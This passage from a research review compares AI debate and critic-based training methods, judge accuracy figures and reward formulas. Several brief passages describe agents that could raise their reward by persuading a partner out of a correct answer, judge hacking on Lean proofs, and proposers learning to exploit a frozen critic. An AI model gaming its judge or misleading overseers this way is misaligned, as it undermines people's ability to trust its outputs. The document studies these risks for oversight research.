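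Only the model that reads the solutions can earn a reward from the exchange. The trainer rewards the first solutions only for being correct, not for being easy to check or for helping the model later. It doesn't reward the critique either, so the model could ignore both solutions and solve the problem again. But the model has a better chance of being right if it can find the error in one of them.

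The baseline was DAPO, a form of RLVR in which the model only solves problems alone. After training, Liu and colleagues tested each model by having five copies of it solve a problem, read each other's solutions once, revise their own and vote. They averaged the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | DAPO: vote before discussion | DAPO: vote after | Self-debate: vote before discussion | Self-debate: vote after |
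|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the largest model, discussion lowered the score by 0.6 points after ordinary training and raised it by 4.9 after self-debate training. Self-debate training uses more computation per step, so Liu and colleagues also stopped one run of the 4-billion-parameter model at 125 steps instead of 200. Its vote scored 51.8% before discussion, a point below the baseline, and 55.8% after discussion, 2.9 points above the baseline. Extra training is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

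They also had a language model grade the 4-billion-parameter model's critiques on whether they identified the real disagreement, made correct and specific criticisms, and responded to the other solutions. These grades are the best evidence about engagement in these studies. The average score rose from 3.17 to 3.74 out of 9. Specificity improved most, from 0.69 to 0.91 out of 2. Correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3, so most of the criticism was still poor. Rewarding the final answer seems to have increased engagement slightly as a side effect, on a task where the prompt had asked for it.

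The trained model could still follow a bad argument. In one discussion, the problem was to simplify (−*k* + 4) + (−2 + 3*k*), which gives 2*k* + 2. Some of the five agents instead gave the coefficient of *k*, which is 2. After reading each other's responses, more agents switched to this wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because the wrong responses were longer. The initial wrong responses averaged 7,121 tokens and the right ones 2,227, so the wrong ones made up most of what each agent read.

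### A critic scored against the answers it reads

*MADA-RL* also rewards the reader, a critic whose score depends partly on how accurate the solutions it reads are. Three generators write those solutions. With a term for length, the critic's full training signal is

2 (*c* − *g*) + *L*,

where *c* is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, *g* is the share of generators that were right, and *L* is a bonus or penalty for length between −0.5 and 0.5. Without the length term, the signal takes these values:

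| Generators that are right | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 2 | 0 |
| Two of three | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| All three | 0 | −2 |

The researchers call this a counterfactual advantage and intend it to teach the critic to correct the generators instead of copying them. The largest positive signal comes when the critic is right and every generator is wrong. But in every row, a right answer scores exactly 2 more than a wrong one, so the subtraction doesn't change which answer the critic should give. Because *g* is a baseline fixed in advance, it affects how much each attempt counts but should cancel out of the average update over many attempts, apart from side effects of limits on the size of each update.

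The length term may discourage engagement. Among a critic's correct attempts at the same problem, the shortest earns an extra 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. If all three generators answer 47, the critic scores highest by repeating 47 as briefly as possible. A critic that writes out its full recount could lose 0.5 for the same answer.

With the same arrangement of three generators, three critics and two rounds, the trained agents averaged 41.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Critics trained with the standard baseline instead of the counterfactual one reached 41.1%. The 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.095), as one would expect if the term mostly cancels out.

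The researchers put more weight on how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus. Their critics did so on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested. But the rate was 18.5% for the untrained model and 19.3% for Open-RS2, a version that other developers had trained without a critic role. The rate also depends on how many mistakes the generators make, and Open-RS2 had the lowest overall accuracy of the models tested. Critics trained on the standard baseline would be a fairer comparison, but the main text gives only accuracy for that baseline.

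The generators in this system train alone, and the system doesn't reward them for helping a critic or reward critics for explaining a mistake to anyone. The researchers write that they make "no claim of explicit argumentation or persuasion between agents".

### Teams without an answer key

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, Dr. MAMR and MADA-RL all compare final answers with an answer key. Park and colleagues use their verifier instead, but they trained it on problems with known answers (7,463 for GSM8K and 10,000 for ANLI). If nobody can easily check the work, the trainer would have to base the team's reward on a fallible judge.

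A team reward is riskier than an adversarial one when the judge is wrong. Suppose a verifier gives the correct answer, 47, a score of 0.6 and gives 53, which comes from double counting, a score of 0.9. Under Park and colleagues' formula, agent A's earlier message earns 0.6 if both agents answer 47 throughout, and 0.9 if both answer 53. An agent can therefore raise its own reward by talking its partner out of the right answer, and neither agent gains by pointing out the double counting. A critic rewarded when the judge rejects the answer would at least have a reason to attack 53.

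Of these signals, only Zhang and colleagues' influence score needs no answer key, because it depends only on the model's own probabilities. On its own, it would reward a misleading message as much as a helpful one. It is useful in their system because the correctness reward is about ten times as strong.

Trainers could instead use problems with known answers and hope that the agents apply the same skill elsewhere. There is some evidence that they do. Park and colleagues trained models on ANLI and tested them on GSM8K, where accuracy after three rounds was 72.0%, compared with 64.0% for untrained models. When they trained on GSM8K and tested on ANLI, accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 46.8%. Liu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on four sets of questions about common sense, medicine and human preferences. The vote after discussion averaged 73.8%, compared with 70.7% for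 the baseline, but most of that lead existed before the discussion, which added only 0.2 points.

These tests still have answer keys, and the benefit disappeared when the agents summarised news articles, a task without a single right answer. Discussion made the summaries less like the reference versions, whichever way Liu and colleagues had trained the model. On a standard measure of overlapping words, their model's score fell from 36.0 to 34.7 after one round and 32.9 after two. They do not claim that their gains will carry over to open-ended or safety-critical work.

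## Whether arguments and rebuttals help the judge

A reward that makes debaters criticise each other is useful only if the criticism improves the judge's verdicts or the answers a model learns to give. Researchers can measure the effect on verdicts without training debaters, by showing a judge the same answers with and without the arguments.

Debate helped most clearly when the judge lacked information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used questions about texts that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. The figures for model judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. But the debaters could quote passages that the judge had never seen, so the gain may come more from the quotations than from rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues (2024)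 added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image reasoning, and used weaker models than the debaters as judges. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, but Elasky and colleagues describe the effects as weak or absent where the judge could see all the relevant material. The later studies concentrate on that case because a judge used in training can usually see the whole problem.

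### More speeches and worse verdicts

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako compared seven formats. In six of them, the judge saw either one solution or two, and with each it read a debate, a consultancy, or no speeches. In the seventh, the judge solved the problem alone. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The debaters chose their own answers, and the judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. The coding tasks came from BigCodeBench+, the group's corrected version of a public benchmark. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

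The puzzles were much harder for the debaters than the coding tasks. Both GPT-5-mini debaters were right in 82% of coding rounds and 44% of puzzle rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67% and 6%.

The judge benefited from seeing a solution from the stronger model but not from reading speeches about it. On the coding tasks, verdicts were significantly more accurate with no speeches than with either form of debate. On the puzzles, the judge did as well with only the solutions as with the best format that included speeches. Debate scored lower than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and scored higher in one.

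The largest difference was in how often the GPT-5-nano judge accepted wrong programs in the two-solution format. It accepted 30% of them when it saw only the programs, 39% when each author also defended its own (consultancy), and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Debate changed 21% of verdicts, 76% of them for the worse, so it worsened about 16% of all verdicts and improved at most 5%.

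These failures come from the rounds that contained a wrong program, which were at most 18% of the total. A judge that accepted every program would have been right about both programs 82% of the time while catching no mistakes. After a debate, GPT-5-nano came close to accepting everything.

### Incentives, credulity and faulty tests

The incentive problem that the group described in June may be real, but it can't be the main reason for the February figures. Nobody trained the debaters, so the payoff could affect their speeches only in the runs where the experimenters kept the best of four speeches. The debaters still answered each other's objections, and the judge did worse. Debate also did worse than consultancy in five of the eight comparisons with a single solution, where the critic had no answer of its own to repeat.

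Elasky and Nakasako blame credulous judges, who they suggest assume that one of two confident opponents must be right. That would explain some of the errors, but a judge who accepted exactly one program whenever both were wrong would accept only half of the wrong programs in those rounds. The 90% rate means the judge usually accepted both, which fits better with the group's preliminary evidence that judges lean towards that verdict.

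Another explanation is that some of the programs counted as wrong were correct. Elasky and Nakasako noticed that debates often exposed faults in the tests and task descriptions that consultancy did not. The description of one task in the original benchmark specifies a series whose length is the number of days in a date range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. They would count as two false acceptances in the experiment, even though the judge had understood the description correctly.

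In their later preprint, Elasky and colleagues attribute the 90% figure to faults of this kind rather than to any inherent weakness of debate. They also say the figure came from the original benchmark, whereas the February post describes the corrected version. The first round of corrections dealt with 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous descriptions. A later review changed 768 of the 1,140 tasks, so the version used in February probably still had many faults.

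Faulty tests alone can't explain the gap between formats, because they affect programs whether or not anyone discusses them. The debaters must also have persuaded the judge to accept more of these programs, for example by pointing out that the description includes both end dates. That is plausible, but the preprint emphasizes critics who attack a program because it will fail a faulty test more than it does this kind of persuasion. Such attacks would make the judge reject more of these programs, when in fact it accepted more.

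The puzzles provide a partial check, since a grid either matches the answer or doesn't. Debate did poorly there too. With one solution from GPT-5-mini and no selection of speeches, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy. When the best of four speeches was kept, debate led 80.1% to 75.0%, its only win. So bad tests may explain the extreme figure on code, but not the general lack of benefit.

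Elasky and Nakasako also report that on the hardest questions, single-solution debate led consultancy by 18.4 points in "answer accuracy". They attribute this to the critic forcing the proposer to deal with possible flaws. It is unclear how that could work, because the proposer wrote its solution before the speeches began. The judge's verdicts on those questions were still more accurate under consultancy.

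### A critic that can agree

The same group, Elasky and colleagues, got better results with stronger models and a critic that could support the proposer. In their preprint and the June update of their post, the critic read the solution and decided whether to agree before the speeches began. The coding problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competitive-programming tasks, and the puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The June update added olympiad-style mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, and each pair lists the debater before the judge.

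| Task and models | Answer only | Answer and its author's defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
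| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The group compares full debate with consultancy, where the author defends its answer, and finds gains in five of the eight tests. The three gains on puzzles and code are between 14 and 16 points. The two on mathematics are about 15 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6 for gpt-oss.

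For mathematics, having the judge read the answer alone is a harder baseline to beat, and it is closer to ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads a solution with no further defence. Compared with this baseline, debate adds 5 points for the larger Qwen pair and nothing for gpt-oss. Most of debate's apparent gain on mathematics came from avoiding the harm of defending the answer, which had made both judges worse. The gains on puzzles and on code with the larger Qwen pair remain, at 15 to 19 points.

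Adding a second defender did not help the judge as adding a critic did. On the coding problems, the group tried two independent consultants, each defending its own program. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one. The critic therefore helped through its assessment, not just by giving the judge more text.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The published gains in accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong answers) make it possible to work out the size of this effect. For the larger Qwen pair on code, accuracy rose by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3, and 73.7% of the programs were right. If acceptance of right programs rose by *x* points and acceptance of wrong ones fell by *y*, then

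0.737*x* + 0.263*y* = 7.6  and  (*x* + *y*) / 2 = 14.3.

This gives an *x* close to 0 and a *y* of about 28. The judge accepted about 28 fewer of every 100 wrong programs after a debate than after consultancy, and it accepted correct programs about equally often after either. The preprint reports that false positives fell by only 7.3 to 10.0 points across the three pairs that gained on code and puzzles, but it appears to measure false positives as a share of all answers.

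The critic had a different effect on the Opus pair when the judge read the critique but no later speeches. Compared with seeing only the answer, Opus 4.5 accepted right answers 33 percentage points more often and wrong answers 8.5 points more often. Without the critique, it had rejected too many right answers to puzzles it could seldom solve itself. A critic that is free to agree can correct this kind of error, while one that always attacks would tend to make it worse.

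### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the five original tests, both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the two that didn't. The researchers call this a hypothesis because five tests can't establish a rule. The tests also can't show which condition matters more, because the two always held or failed together.

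Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including in the two pairs where debate did not help. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of solutions. They had considered using the size of this gap as a simpler predictor of whether debate helps, but a critic that is better at checking than at solving adds nothing if the judge can already check just as well.

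A review of the transcripts provides the evidence that judges checked the critic's claims. When the judges in the three improving pairs reached the right verdict, they had done their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise what the critic had written instead.

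The June post is more critical of the successful judges, describing their behaviour as probably just "rubber stamping" because their recall fell sharply when the critic was wrong. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The review counted checking only in correct verdicts, so it can't show what the judge did when the critic misled it. A judge might also work through an example, make a mistake, and end up agreeing with the critic.

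Copying alone could produce the first of the two conditions. A judge that adopts the critic's verdict gets the critic's score, so it improves by the gap between the critic's ability and its own. In the pairs where the judge improved, its macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. Copying would produce this result, but so could careful checking that usually confirmed the critic's verdict.

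Further tests on the coding problems are consistent with this. The researchers replaced the 35B judge with a 122B model, the same size as the debaters, and also tried a simpler judge prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example and produce a failing input before rejecting a program. With the 35B judge, the simpler prompt cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the larger judge, the advantage was 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 points, no longer statistically significant, under the simpler one. Full debate's score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four versions, while consultancy's improved.

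About half of the 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that had lowered the baseline score, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the better estimate. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. A judge as capable as the critic has little to learn from it, so these results are more relevant to a weak judge supervising a stronger model than to a model checking its equal.

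Copying also limits which errors a judge can catch. The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, rather than by inventing objections. In a pilot debate on a problem about giving sweets to 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which didn't match the official answer, but the critic called the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. Both debaters were copies of one model, and the judge always came from the same company and usually from the same model family. A commenter suggested that related models may overlook the same mistakes. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test critics from other families.

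### The argument over macro-F1

The commenter who objected to macro-F1 argued that it could make debate look useful even if every verdict were a guess. According to the commenter, if half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random would score 0.5, while one that accepts 90% at random would score 0.18.

The direction is right, but the second figure is too low for macro-F1. If a share π of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share *p* at random, the expected scores are

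*F*<sub>right</sub> = 2π*p* / (π + *p*)  and  *F*<sub>wrong</sub> = 2(1 − π)(1 − *p*) / (2 − π − *p*).

With π at 0.5 and *p* at 0.9, these are 0.64 and 0.17, which average to 0.40. The 0.18 is close to the score for wrong answers alone. Still, a gap of 0.10 between two judges with no knowledge would be large enough to mislead.

In their reply, Elasky and colleagues made the same calculation with their own data for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges accepting answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point. The observed difference was 14 points, so the lower acceptance rate after debate explains very little of the gain.

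All five gains also remained significant under Youden's J, which is twice balanced accuracy minus 1. The 14.3-point gain in balanced accuracy on code therefore means that the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers grew by about 0.29. The gains in ordinary accuracy were smaller: about 11 points for each of the two puzzle pairs, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the two mathematics results.

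The group's example of a judge that accepted every answer and scored 0.378 doesn't match the table. The example came from the Opus consultancy, for which the table gives 0.615, and a judge that accepts every answer can't score above 0.5. The reply may refer to a different run. The argument about random judges doesn't depend on this example.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

The critic's first message provided all of the benefit. In the three pairs that improved on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals changed macro-F1 by at most 2 points on the eight tests in the table, except for the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics, where they lowered it by 5.

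This result covers only the discussion after the critic's opening message. The opening message already engages with the solution when it points to a specific inconsistency in a grid or an input on which a program fails. The later discussion added nothing, but the format may have left little to discuss, since the critic had already explained its position, neither side could change positions, and both spoke simultaneously in each round. If the critic had agreed with the proposer, they had no disagreement to discuss.

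Longer transcripts sometimes led the judge to make mistakes. Elasky and colleagues looked at coding rounds in which both debaters thought the program was correct and the judge agreed until it read the rebuttals. In these rounds, the judge tended to make up its own example of an input that broke the program, often through an arithmetic mistake, and then overrule both debaters. The sceptical prompt seemed to encourage this.

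The researchers limit their conclusion to verdicts at the time of answering. Rebuttals might still help in training, where a critic learns to exploit the judge and the proposer needs a way to respond, as in the DeepMind test with a weakened judge.

### Imitating training by selection

Arcadia Alignment tried to study that pressure without a training run, using the sampling method described earlier. The method selects the best option for each player, starting with the last speaker and working back to the proposer.

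In a small invented version, one solution to the counting problem gives the right answer, 47, and another gives 53. The table shows the probability the judge assigns to each being right, first after reading the solution by itself and then after reading it with each of four critiques.

| What the judge reads | 47 | 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| With each of the four critiques | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.20, 0.13 |
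| Average over the critiques | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Critic uses the more damaging of two | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The last row uses the ranking formula from the earlier discussion of untrained critics. With four critiques and two draws, the probabilities that the critic uses each critique, from least to most damaging, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

The proposer then draws twice at random from its solutions and keeps the one with the higher score, so it ends up with the higher-scoring solution three quarters of the time. Without a critic, that solution is 53, which is wrong, so the proposer is right 25% of the time. With a critic that picks at random, it is 47, which is correct, so the proposer is right 75% of the time. A stronger critic widens the gap between the two scores from 0.15 to 0.25, but accuracy stays at 75% because the order doesn't change.

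For each question, the real experiment generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 calls to the debater model and cost about $500 per question. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only yes or no, and the group calculated a score from the probabilities of the two words. For the main results, the group chose questions on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate above 5% and at most 60% over eight attempts.

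Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on programming problems until a critic was added. On ARC-AGI puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points without a critic. Adding a critic also countered judge hacking on formal proofs in Lean.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Letting the proposer think for as long as the extra speeches would take was less effective than debate on programming and puzzles, and more effective on Lean proofs.

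The benefit of rebuttals on programming and puzzles seems to conflict with the result from Elasky and colleagues. One difference is that Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade the critic to concede, so it had to attack right answers too, and a rebuttal could answer those false attacks. The proposer also saw the critique before replying. A critic that can agree makes fewer false attacks, so a rebuttal has less to correct. The judge's one-word answers are a less likely explanation, because letting the judge reason first on the programming problems mainly improved the results without a critic and otherwise changed little.

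On average, strengthening the rebuttal made no detectable difference, and neither did strengthening the critic. The group's examples suggest that whether a stronger critic helps depends on whether it can find a concrete failure. On five of the ten programming questions, selection favoured critiques with a successful counterexample, and accuracy rose. On another question, even the most damaging critiques lacked one, and selecting them lowered accuracy.

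One of the counterexamples deserves a closer look. The problem describes a tree with a centre and *N* arms, each with *M* points. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps until every point has been visited. The proposer guessed the formula

*NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1)

from a single sample, in which two arms of two points give 20. A weaker critique tried several small cases, decided that the formula matched them all, and left the judge with a 59% chance that the program was right. A stronger critique tried two arms of one point each, claimed that the true answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and brought the judge's estimate down to zero.

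The critic was right that the program's formula fails on that input, but miscalculated the correct output. The walker needs one step to reach the first end point and an average of four more to reach the other, so the program should return 5. The judge accepted the objection and reached the right verdict, but this is weak evidence that the judge had followed the argument.

### Frozen critics in two studies

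Arcadia Alignment succeeded with a fixed critic, but Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a frozen one in preliminary training runs. They report those runs in one sentence and don't name the frozen model, so any explanation of the conflict is tentative.

The judges may be part of the explanation. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could reason at length and solved two thirds of the problems alone, so a frozen critic may have added little. Similarly, debate's advantage shrank when Elasky and colleagues upgraded the judge. Their first condition would predict no benefit if the frozen critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a trained critic did help the same judge.

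The methods also differ in how many critiques affect each solution's score. Arcadia Alignment scores a solution by the judge's average response to all 50 critiques, so even its "unoptimised" critic has the advantage of averaging. In the DeepMind runs, each sampled solution received one critique, and its reward depended on that critique alone.

In the invented example, half of the critiques of 53, the wrong answer, are weak. When 53 receives a weak critique, it scores higher than 47 whatever critique 47 receives. If each solution receives one random critique, the wrong answer therefore scores higher 50% of the time. If the critic uses the more damaging of two critiques, 53 receives a weak one only when both are weak, so it scores higher 25% of the time. Improving the critic this way halves the errors when each solution gets one critique, but makes no difference when the score is an average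 over all its critiques.

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post supports this explanation. It separated the effect of averaging over more critiques from the effect of choosing harsher ones. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing harsher critiques had very little, except on programming problems with both a critique and a rebuttal. A trainer with a frozen critic could also average over several critiques of each solution, though this would take more compute. Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, so relying on one critique should slow learning more than it misdirects it.

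Selection also depends only on which solution scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the size of the difference. In the example, the stronger critic raised that difference from 0.15 to 0.25 without changing the order. The larger difference could speed up training, but Arcadia Alignment's accuracy measure would not change.

The biggest difference is in how much pressure the proposer is under, since only a long training run lets it learn tricks that a frozen critic never exposes. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter once the proposer has learned to exploit the frozen one. Its experiments may have stopped just short of that point, since in some of them accuracy with a critic was starting to curve downwards at the highest levels of selection.
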